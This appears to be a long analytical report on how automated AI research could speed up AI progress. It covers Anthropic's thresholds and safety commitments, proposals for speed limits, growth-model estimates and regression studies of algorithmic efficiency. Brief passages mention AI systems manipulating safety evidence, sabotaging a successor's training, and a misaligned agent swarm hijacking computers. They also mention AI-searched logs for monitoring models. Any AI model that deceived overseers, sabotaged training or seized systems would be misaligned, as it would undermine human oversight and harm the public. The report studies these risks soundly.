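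The argument from slow adoption is a good one about jobs and productivity, but much weaker about attacks. Slow adoption also holds back defenders, because thousands of organisations have to install a protection before it is widespread, while an attack needs only one willing user. Some dangers, including theft of the weights and sabotage of a successor's training, require no adoption outside the laboratory. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, about as misaligned as the one in the OpenAI incident, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This forecast could easily be wrong, but slow adoption in places like hospitals is no reason to dismiss it.

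Defence may speed up too. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes AI systems as among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. How much this helps depends on how much of the defensive work AI can do. Toner and colleagues describe Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.

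Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles, and AI can do four months of a six-month review four times as fast. The other two months, spent on laboratory trials and human deliberation, take as long as before. The review then takes three months, during which AI advances as much as it previously did in six. If AI can speed up only two of the six months, the review takes four and a half months, during which AI makes nine months of progress at the old pace. Even if AI did its part instantly, the review would still take four months, equivalent to eight months of progress at the old pace. Giving AI more of the review also makes the result depend on the honesty of the systems doing it, which the review is partly meant to establish.

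Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to bring forward many such cures. A delay also achieves little unless somebody uses the time. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. With current models, he argues, an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of delay close to the dangerous level would reduce risk far more than a month several years earlier.

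### What crossing the threshold calls for

Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least the ASL-4 security standard for any model that crossed the acceleration threshold. An AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a package of safeguards, and Anthropic intended the fourth level to stop states from stealing model weights. The company also expected to need an affirmative case, a written argument that identifies the risks from a model pursuing unintended goals and explains how the developer has reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic made these commitments while ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

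In the 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that any developer at the threshold make a strong argument for three claims. The first is that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, would become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. This would probably require security close to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which should stop most ordinary operations by the world's leading hacking institutions. The second is that malicious insiders would gain no significant help either, even those with the most access. This includes the company's chief executive, whereas Anthropic's 2025 security standard for current models left out sophisticated insiders. The third is that the developer's models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe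 on their own. The argument for this claim should allow for the possibility that AI systems manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic itself promises less than this. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the company commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These include doing ambitious security research, keeping central logs of all critical AI development, and using AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic describes them as public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

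Anthropic must obtain external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. At least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must then see an almost complete version, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. In November 2026, the company said that it had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not. This distinction can affect whether external review is required because, on a literal reading, meeting the threshold through an expected trend might not make any particular model highly capable.

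Anthropic commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a model at this level and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such a case. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

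These conditions leave out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Faster progress also makes it harder to tell whether the conditions are met, because companies would keep more of their best systems out of public view for longer.

### From promise to recommendation

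Before 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It gave three reasons for changing this policy. First, capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others that a danger had arrived. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND described SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

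A collective action problem underlies these reasons. If one careful developer stops and the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety case, with similar standards across countries.

The problem with this reasoning is that every developer can use it. If each waits for proof that the others are being careful, nobody has to go first, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. The reasoning also assumes that a pause by one company does little to slow the rest, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If competitors move faster because a leader shows them what is possible, a pause by that leader would slow them too. The argument for acting alone depends heavily on the size of this effect,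 which nobody has measured.

Others doubt that the industry should be making these decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. That is a good reason to have someone else write and enforce the rules, though it does not show that they are wrong. In Anthropic's defence, an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that the company would have redefined when it became inconvenient.

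### Proposals to limit the pace

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that slowing AI development was fundamentally impossible, because authoritarian states would continue. By June his company, Anthropic, was arguing that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development while society and alignment research catch up, in a post by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro (Quartz, 2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down (Fortune, 2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

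Amodei's essay of September 12 went further and called for a slower pace straight away. He gave two reasons, the acceleration since about that summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building AI, and the incident with OpenAI's agents. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
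2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Puel's (2026) commentary on the essay, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, described Anthropic's commitment as the first time a laboratory had committed to such measures on its own, but considered the measures modest. An evaluator inside a company does not slow development, but no agreement on pace would be credible without one.

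The US government's first response was also voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, with the companies policing themselves.

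On November 30 Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At present speeds the wait would have little effect. If a company has a new model every four months, a 14-day wait makes the cycle at most about 12 per cent longer, and less if work continues with the previous model. The effect would be larger if the cycle shortened. With a new model every month, the wait could slow the cycle by almost a third, and it would limit self-improvement to 26 rounds a year however fast the research became.

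On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and it would rise over time. At each level, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI suggested perplexity as one measure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company also said it had paused training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at a competitive disadvantage.

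OpenAI's proposal limits the level of capability, and the pace then depends on how quickly developers can prove their safeguards, so AI development can speed up if safety research does. This directly addresses the risk of safeguards arriving late, but it requires people to recognise when a model reaches each level, which has always been the difficulty with capability thresholds. A speed limit needs an agreed measure of progress instead of a list of dangerous levels. Limiting chips would be easier to enforce but would not limit algorithmic progress. In Anthropic's example, where compute and algorithms each contribute threefold growth a year, freezing compute would halve the normal pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. If AI then tripled the speed of algorithmic progress, effective compute would still grow 27-fold a year, one and a half times the normal pace on the same scale.

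Congress may become more receptive in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though a bill could meet a chilly response from the White House (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Even a bill that passed would need time to take effect. If a limit on pace applied 18 months after Congress passed it, for example, effective compute would grow 27-fold in the meantime at the normal pace of 9-fold a year, and 729-fold at the doubled pace.

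## Growth models of automated AI research

A threshold on speed matters only if AI could double the pace of progress by doing AI research. Questions of this kind can be studied with a model that economists built to study how research makes a whole economy more productive. The model leaves out almost everything about how a laboratory works, but it shows which few quantities determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

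### How research improves software

The model tracks the level of AI software, S, which covers every source of progress except hardware: algorithms, data and post-training. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count software as doubling when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. The other quantity is research input, I, the amount of research effort at a given moment. The economist Charles Jones linked the two in 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the link as

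growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ measures how much extra parallel effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but below 1 the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0.5, software that is four times better grows half as fast for the same research effort.

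Ideas get harder to find because people use up the easy ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI that each brought a large, one-time gain: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on.

Software can still grow exponentially if research input does too. Its growth rate depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input (all the work done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative input makes software four times better, while if r is 0.5, cumulative input has to quadruple for software to double.

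### How long the next doubling takes

While people do the research, research input grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI takes over all of the research and the hardware stays fixed, each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce, because a doubling is defined as an improvement equivalent to running twice as many copies.

Take the simple case of λ = 1. Since software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research, each successive doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing it, so

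time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r = 2, the ratio is 0.71 and progress speeds up, with successive doublings taking 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If r = 0.7, the ratio is 1.35 and progress slows down, with doublings taking 12, 16 and 22 months. If r = 1, every doubling takes equally long.

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson explained this with the example of an AI researcher that doubles its own efficiency by writing three papers in three months, so that two copies can then run. If the next doubling needs four papers, the two copies finish in two months, even though the problem has become harder. If it needs eight, they take four months. Diminishing returns therefore prevent acceleration only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

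At r = 2, the formula makes doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, about ten months if the first takes three. Real software must have limits, so Davidson and Houlden make r fall towards zero as software approaches a ceiling. They also drop the assumption that λ = 1. In their version the exponent is p(1/r − 1), where p is the number of times the pace doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. Their median for p is 0.3, which turns the ratio of 0.71 into 0.90 and the ratio of 1.35 into 1.09. Progress still speeds up only if r is above 1, but its pace changes much more gradually.

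### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input over the same years. Erdil and colleagues survey this method and more complex statistical ones. For the chess program Stockfish, they converted improvements in play between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing and found an r of about 0.83. For US economic productivity, they found an r of only about 0.25.

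Their work also shows how little such data can establish. American productivity and the number of American researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as informative as three for separating λ from β. The ratio r was easier to estimate, but only by assuming that research effort had raised productivity, and the data could not rule out that it had no effect. Estimates for AI face a similar problem. Staff numbers and the hardware for experiments have grown together, so an estimate based on staff alone may include gains that came from the hardware.

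Forethought, a research organisation, has made the best-known case that r is high enough. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of researchers, and concludes that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing. Davidson and Houlden then estimated what r would be once AI had automated research, starting from a figure for computer vision and adjusting it step by step.

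| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Hardware for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware with its own easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves | 1.2 |

The adjustments are much larger than the gap between the final figure and 1. The second line doubles r based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the final figure would be well below 1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate involves guesswork and use a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

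Two papers from the autumn of 2026 put r almost exactly at the dividing line. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. Tadepalli instead uses the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. This cost falls about 2.5-fold a year and research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also compares the published estimates, including two that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for Epoch AI in 2025.

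| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several software fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | None given |
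| Tadepalli | Cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These figures don't all measure the same thing, and several draw on the same few datasets, so their agreement on values near 1 is weaker evidence than it appears. The main uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli's sources give estimates from 0.09 to 1.17 on a logarithmic scale, a thirteenfold difference, and the lowest would put r at about 0.1.

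Tadepalli also objects that the standard model counts only the total amount of research effort, which implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli therefore separates the efficiency of AI researchers from the share of research tasks they can do, and shows that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Otherwise, either the tasks left to people slow down the rest, or a fixed number of AI workers is spread over ever more tasks. The share of tasks seems to be growing fast enough, with returns of 3.45 on the same scale, so efficiency is the likely constraint. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because it reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs.

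Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats the issue as empirical, since returns above 1 could bring explosive growth and returns below 1 a gradual slowdown. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, doubted that explosive growth would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Forethought expects a much larger improvement. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that, once AI can do all AI research, more than three years of overall progress will happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years' will. Both forecasts assume no pause to check whether the new systems are safe.

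### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a company with a million automated researchers and the same chips as before could end up with a very long queue for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The standard formula for combining them is

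research input = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. If the weights are equal and compute is fixed, the result ranges from almost nothing to a vast increase.

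| σ | Research input from 900 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2.58 | About 300-fold |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research input. Any σ below 1 implies a similar ceiling, so an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could have set one off without AI, which is hard to believe.

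Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they examined how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

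Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of operations, because researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the best current models, which keep growing. Although each operation became cheaper, the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. The same 27 observations can therefore support either an explosion or a complete bottleneck, depending on whether operations or experiments are counted.

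The data are not good enough to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute in every company and every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The size of the fraction doesn't affect the result, because a constant multiple drops out of the calculation, but assuming that it never changed implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed either. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. When they calculated compute prices in another way, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below the crucial value of 1.

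The two readings differ on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought expects the bottleneck to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an explosion, because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past and could do so again. Whitfill and Wu object that a better algorithm makes an experiment more powerful but does the same for the frontier model the experiment is supposed to resemble, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. Forethought's argument works if results from small models carry over to large ones, but is much weaker if they do not.

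More labour could also get more out of each experiment. Davidson suggests that AI systems could find bugs before a run starts, stop runs once the answer is clear, and spend weeks studying the results. He considers the need for large experiments the strongest objection to a rapid speed-up, though not a decisive one. Long training runs are easier to get around. In his example, a company with a 10,000-fold software gain could train for one month instead of three and still keep a gain of over 3,000-fold.

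The estimates of r do not resolve this problem, because Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1 and Tadepalli's model omits compute for experiments. The scale of training can also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if new algorithms help only in larger training runs, even much better algorithms would bring limited gains until a company had more hardware.

### From productivity to progress

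The same model shows why a large productivity uplift may make only a small difference to progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes coding four times as fast and coding takes up half of a researcher's time, the researcher gets 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as much done.

Research depends on compute as well as labour. If σ is 1 and the two have equal weight, a 1.6-fold rise in labour multiplies research input by the square root of 1.6, or about 1.26. Davidson and Houlden assume that faster work, unlike extra workers, brings no duplication, so software also improves 1.26 times as fast. But software accounts for only about half of AI progress, and hardware growth continues as before, so the overall pace rises by half of 26 per cent, or 13 per cent. In Anthropic's example, yearly growth in effective compute would rise from 9-fold to about 12-fold, whereas doubling the pace would raise it to 81-fold.

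In general,

overall speed-up = ½ + ½ × (productivity uplift)^½

The two coefficients of one half outside the exponent are the shares of progress that come from hardware and software, and the exponent is labour's weight in research. Doubling the overall pace requires software progress to triple in speed, as in Anthropic's example, so researchers have to become nine times as productive. The required uplift is larger if it resembles hiring more people, who get in each other's way.

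| Productivity uplift | Overall pace if each researcher works faster | Overall pace if the uplift is like hiring more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4-fold | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 9-fold | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 39-fold | 3.6 times | 2 times |

A weight of a half for labour may be too high, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of a third, doubling the overall pace would take a 27-fold uplift. If σ were 0.5 and the weights were equal, no uplift could double the overall pace, because research input could at most double, which would raise the overall pace by only half.

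The formula understates AI's contribution if AI does more than save researchers time, for example by choosing better experiments than they would. Full automation is a much bigger change than any uplift in the table. Davidson and Houlden calculate that their 900-fold increase in labour would make software progress about 15 times as fast. After comparing this with surveys of researchers and other forecasts, they settle on a median estimate of 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. If software progress were 8 times as fast, the overall pace would be four times normal even if hardware stopped growing. If it were twice as fast, the overall pace would be one and a half times normal with hardware still growing, which is below Anthropic's threshold.

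### Speed-ups that fade and speed-ups that feed themselves

Suppose a coding assistant makes a company's researchers twice as productive but never improves. Progress speeds up once, then continues at the new pace or slows again as ideas get harder to find. AI improvements keep accelerating progress only if each one speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI's contribution alone is enough to keep progress accelerating, with no growth in staff or hardware. Automating all the research does not guarantee this, since r can still be below 1.

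AI progress can speed up dramatically even if the speed-up later fades. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, as they measure it, has been doubling every three months. If full automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Suppose r stays at 0.7 and p is 0.3, so that each doubling takes 9 per cent longer than the one before. Software would still double more than 15 times in the first year instead of the usual four. That would equal almost two years of overall AI progress at the earlier pace with no new hardware, and nearly two and a half if hardware kept growing as usual. But by the end of the year, software would be improving only twice as fast as before automation, and its progress would still be slowing.

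Such a year would pass Anthropic's test of doubling the pace, and automation would clearly be the cause. It should still not meet the July 2026 threshold, because further acceleration would not be likely. An observer could not distinguish it from the start of a runaway process using the year's total alone, but could by looking at progress month by month or at how much each new model added to research.

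Even a speed-up that feeds on itself may stop early. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after about seven doublings of software, which would take less than three months at that speed. Most of the acceleration in this case comes from the initial jump, and the feedback mainly sustains it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe other "growth spurts" that could look like the start of an explosion. AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others, especially where it can quickly check the result. If two processes each use half of the computing and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises 1.8-fold, and further improvement to that process alone can never more than double the original total. AI could also improve quickly at the narrow skills that research needs, such as optimising code, and more slowly at everything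 else. Anthropic's threshold is about aggregate capabilities, so an acceleration confined to those skills might not count.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI was to a self-sustaining acceleration. One more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index takes roughly 15 per cent more effective compute. If r is 1, getting that from better algorithms takes roughly 15 per cent more research. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues considered very likely too high. Even that uplift, spread over the 16 points gained between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, comes to about 9 per cent per point, which is below the 15 per cent required.

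That figure averages over a period in which AI went from doubtful use in research to doing a great deal of it. The latest points probably added more than the first ones, so the gain per point could now be closer to 15 per cent than the average suggests. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Anthropic's threshold is also easier to meet in one respect, because it does not assume that hardware and staff stay constant. If AI's contribution is growing and spending on chips continues to rise, the pace of progress could double and keep increasing, even if the feedback from AI would die out without the added spending.

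## Statistical estimates from past models

Both the growth models and Anthropic's threshold require an estimate of how fast training methods improve. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain over AlexNet, or about 1.7-fold a year. They tested this directly, but only on one task and from one starting point.

Later researchers used regression, a statistical method that finds the equation that best fits a set of data. It lets them use hundreds of models that nobody built to be compared. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* applied regression to image classifiers and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year.

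### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues did the same for language models. They collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own, all on three standard sets of test text. For 231 of these models, from 2012 to 2023, they had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text that the analysis needed. They then kept at most three models from each paper, since models from one paper often share an innovation that would otherwise count several times.

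Their equation is a scaling law in which methods improve with time:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−μt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−νt)

E is the lowest possible loss and t is time in years. Without the two exponentials, this is the ordinary scaling law, with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D. The exponentials shrink the two reducible parts of the loss each year, even if N and D stay the same. The rates μ and ν measure how fast methods improve.

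A reduction in error can be converted into an equivalent amount of data. If β is 0.2 and better methods shrink the data term by 20 per cent in a year, the effect is the same as training on about three times as much text, because 1.25^5 is about 3. The doubling time of data efficiency is (β/ν) × ln 2, and that of parameter efficiency is (α/μ) × ln 2. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the reciprocal of the doubling time of effective compute is the sum of the reciprocals of these two doubling times. Almost all the gains Ho and colleagues found came through the data term.

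Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the rest. In their preferred version, efficiency doubled every 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Across the versions, it doubled about every 8 months, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Eight months corresponds to 2.8-fold a year, the same as the algorithmic factor in Anthropic's 2025 baseline. The interval across versions corresponds to about 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, though Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the fastest rates.

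The estimates are uncertain partly because developers adopted better methods and increased training compute at the same time. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls by 13 per cent a year while training compute grows fourfold. The share of that fall due to compute depends on the scaling exponent, which determines how much the loss falls for a given increase in compute.

| Scaling exponent | Share of the improvement due to compute | Implied efficiency gain per year |
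|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | None |
| 0.05 | Half | 4-fold |
| 0.025 | A quarter | 64-fold |

All three rows fit the yearly trend equally well. To choose between them, researchers need to compare models that differ in size or in methods, but not both. Records of past models contain only a few such comparisons.

Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to compute and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. They calculated these shares using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. The share due to algorithms fell over time. It was about 32 per cent of the improvement between a network from 2012 and an early transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) from 2018, and 13 per cent between that transformer and DeepMind's Gopher in 2021.

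Companies were increasing compute much faster by then, so the share due to algorithms would have fallen even if algorithms had kept improving at the same rate. The smaller share therefore does not mean that research had slowed down, and Ho and colleagues found no clear drop in the rate of algorithmic improvement.

They also looked for a speed-up by allowing one rate of progress before a chosen year and another after it, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was always faster in the later period, but the difference was usually small and was pronounced only for the split at 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a weaker one. This method struggles to detect a change of pace even in eleven years of data, so it is of little use to a company that needs to notice one within months.

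The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and better prompting. It also ends in 2023, before the first reasoning models and before AI systems could do much AI research. It is therefore a reasonable source for the threshold's baseline of progress without AI's help, but only for the pretraining part.

### Finished models and the capability index

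Benchmarks test finished models, so an estimate based on them includes post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results on many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, then relates the score to the model's training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score and F is the training compute. The slope k sets how much the score rises when compute grows by a given factor, and b represents the quality of the methods. If b rises, a model reaches the same score with less compute.

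To avoid the problem of compute and methods growing together, the researchers estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Differences within a family therefore came from scale alone. They had enough data for three Meta families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

They then used this k to calculate b for models at the frontier of capability and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency gain is

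e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year

Frontier scores were rising by about 0.55 a year on the same scale, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the improvement. According to Epoch AI, the data include models released up to November 17, 2025.

The weak point is k, which depends on only twelve models. The three families give very different answers.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year | 95 per cent interval |
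|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k raises the estimate because it attributes less of the rise in scores to compute and more to better methods, and because it makes each point on the scale worth more compute. The researchers were more suspicious of the result for Llama 3.1, but they could not explain the difference and had no strong reason to exclude that family. The central estimate is therefore 6-fold, with a range of 4-fold to 20-fold from the choice of family alone and 1-fold to 50-fold with statistical error included.

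Other ways of analysing the data don't narrow the range. When the researchers estimated k from every model with known training compute, the estimated efficiency gain at the frontier fell to 2.7-fold a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the analysis attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. But when they fitted compute and release date in a single regression, the estimate rose to 20-fold a year. Adding distilled models to the main analysis made little difference, giving an estimate of 5-fold a year.

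The 2024 study's 2.8-fold estimate is for pretraining loss, while this study's 6-fold estimate is for the abilities of finished models. Because the measures differ and the intervals overlap widely, the higher figure does not show an acceleration. The 6-fold estimate is more comparable to the 8.4-fold that Anthropic assumed in 2025 for algorithms and post-training together. The 6-fold central estimate is somewhat lower, but 8.4-fold is well within its range.

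The compute figures are another source of error, because developers rarely publish them. Kaplan has written that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, they will underestimate how much methods have improved. Reasoning models cause the opposite error. They use much more compute when they answer, but the equation includes only training compute, so it counts any gain from the extra compute as an improvement in methods.

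The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard design at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. As companies trained larger models, efficiency would then seem to improve even if nobody had invented anything new. Davidson thinks this matters little if a company compares models built a few months apart. It could matter a lot in a study that spans several years, during which training runs grew by orders of magnitude.

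### Catch-up is not frontier progress

Algorithmic progress comes in two kinds, and the threshold concerns only one of them. Frontier progress is the capability that better methods add to the most capable model at a given level of compute. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an older model. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the older model and the one that matches it both exist.

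Matching an existing model is also likely to be faster than being the first to reach its level. A developer that is catching up can train on the existing model's outputs, copy whatever its makers published and be confident that the goal is achievable. The first developer may also have used far more compute than it needed, which makes the next model look like a breakthrough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would come to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

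The same paper contains a catch-up estimate, which the researchers used only as a check. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability and tracked how the smallest training compute in each band fell over time. The median decline was about 10-fold a year, but the bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

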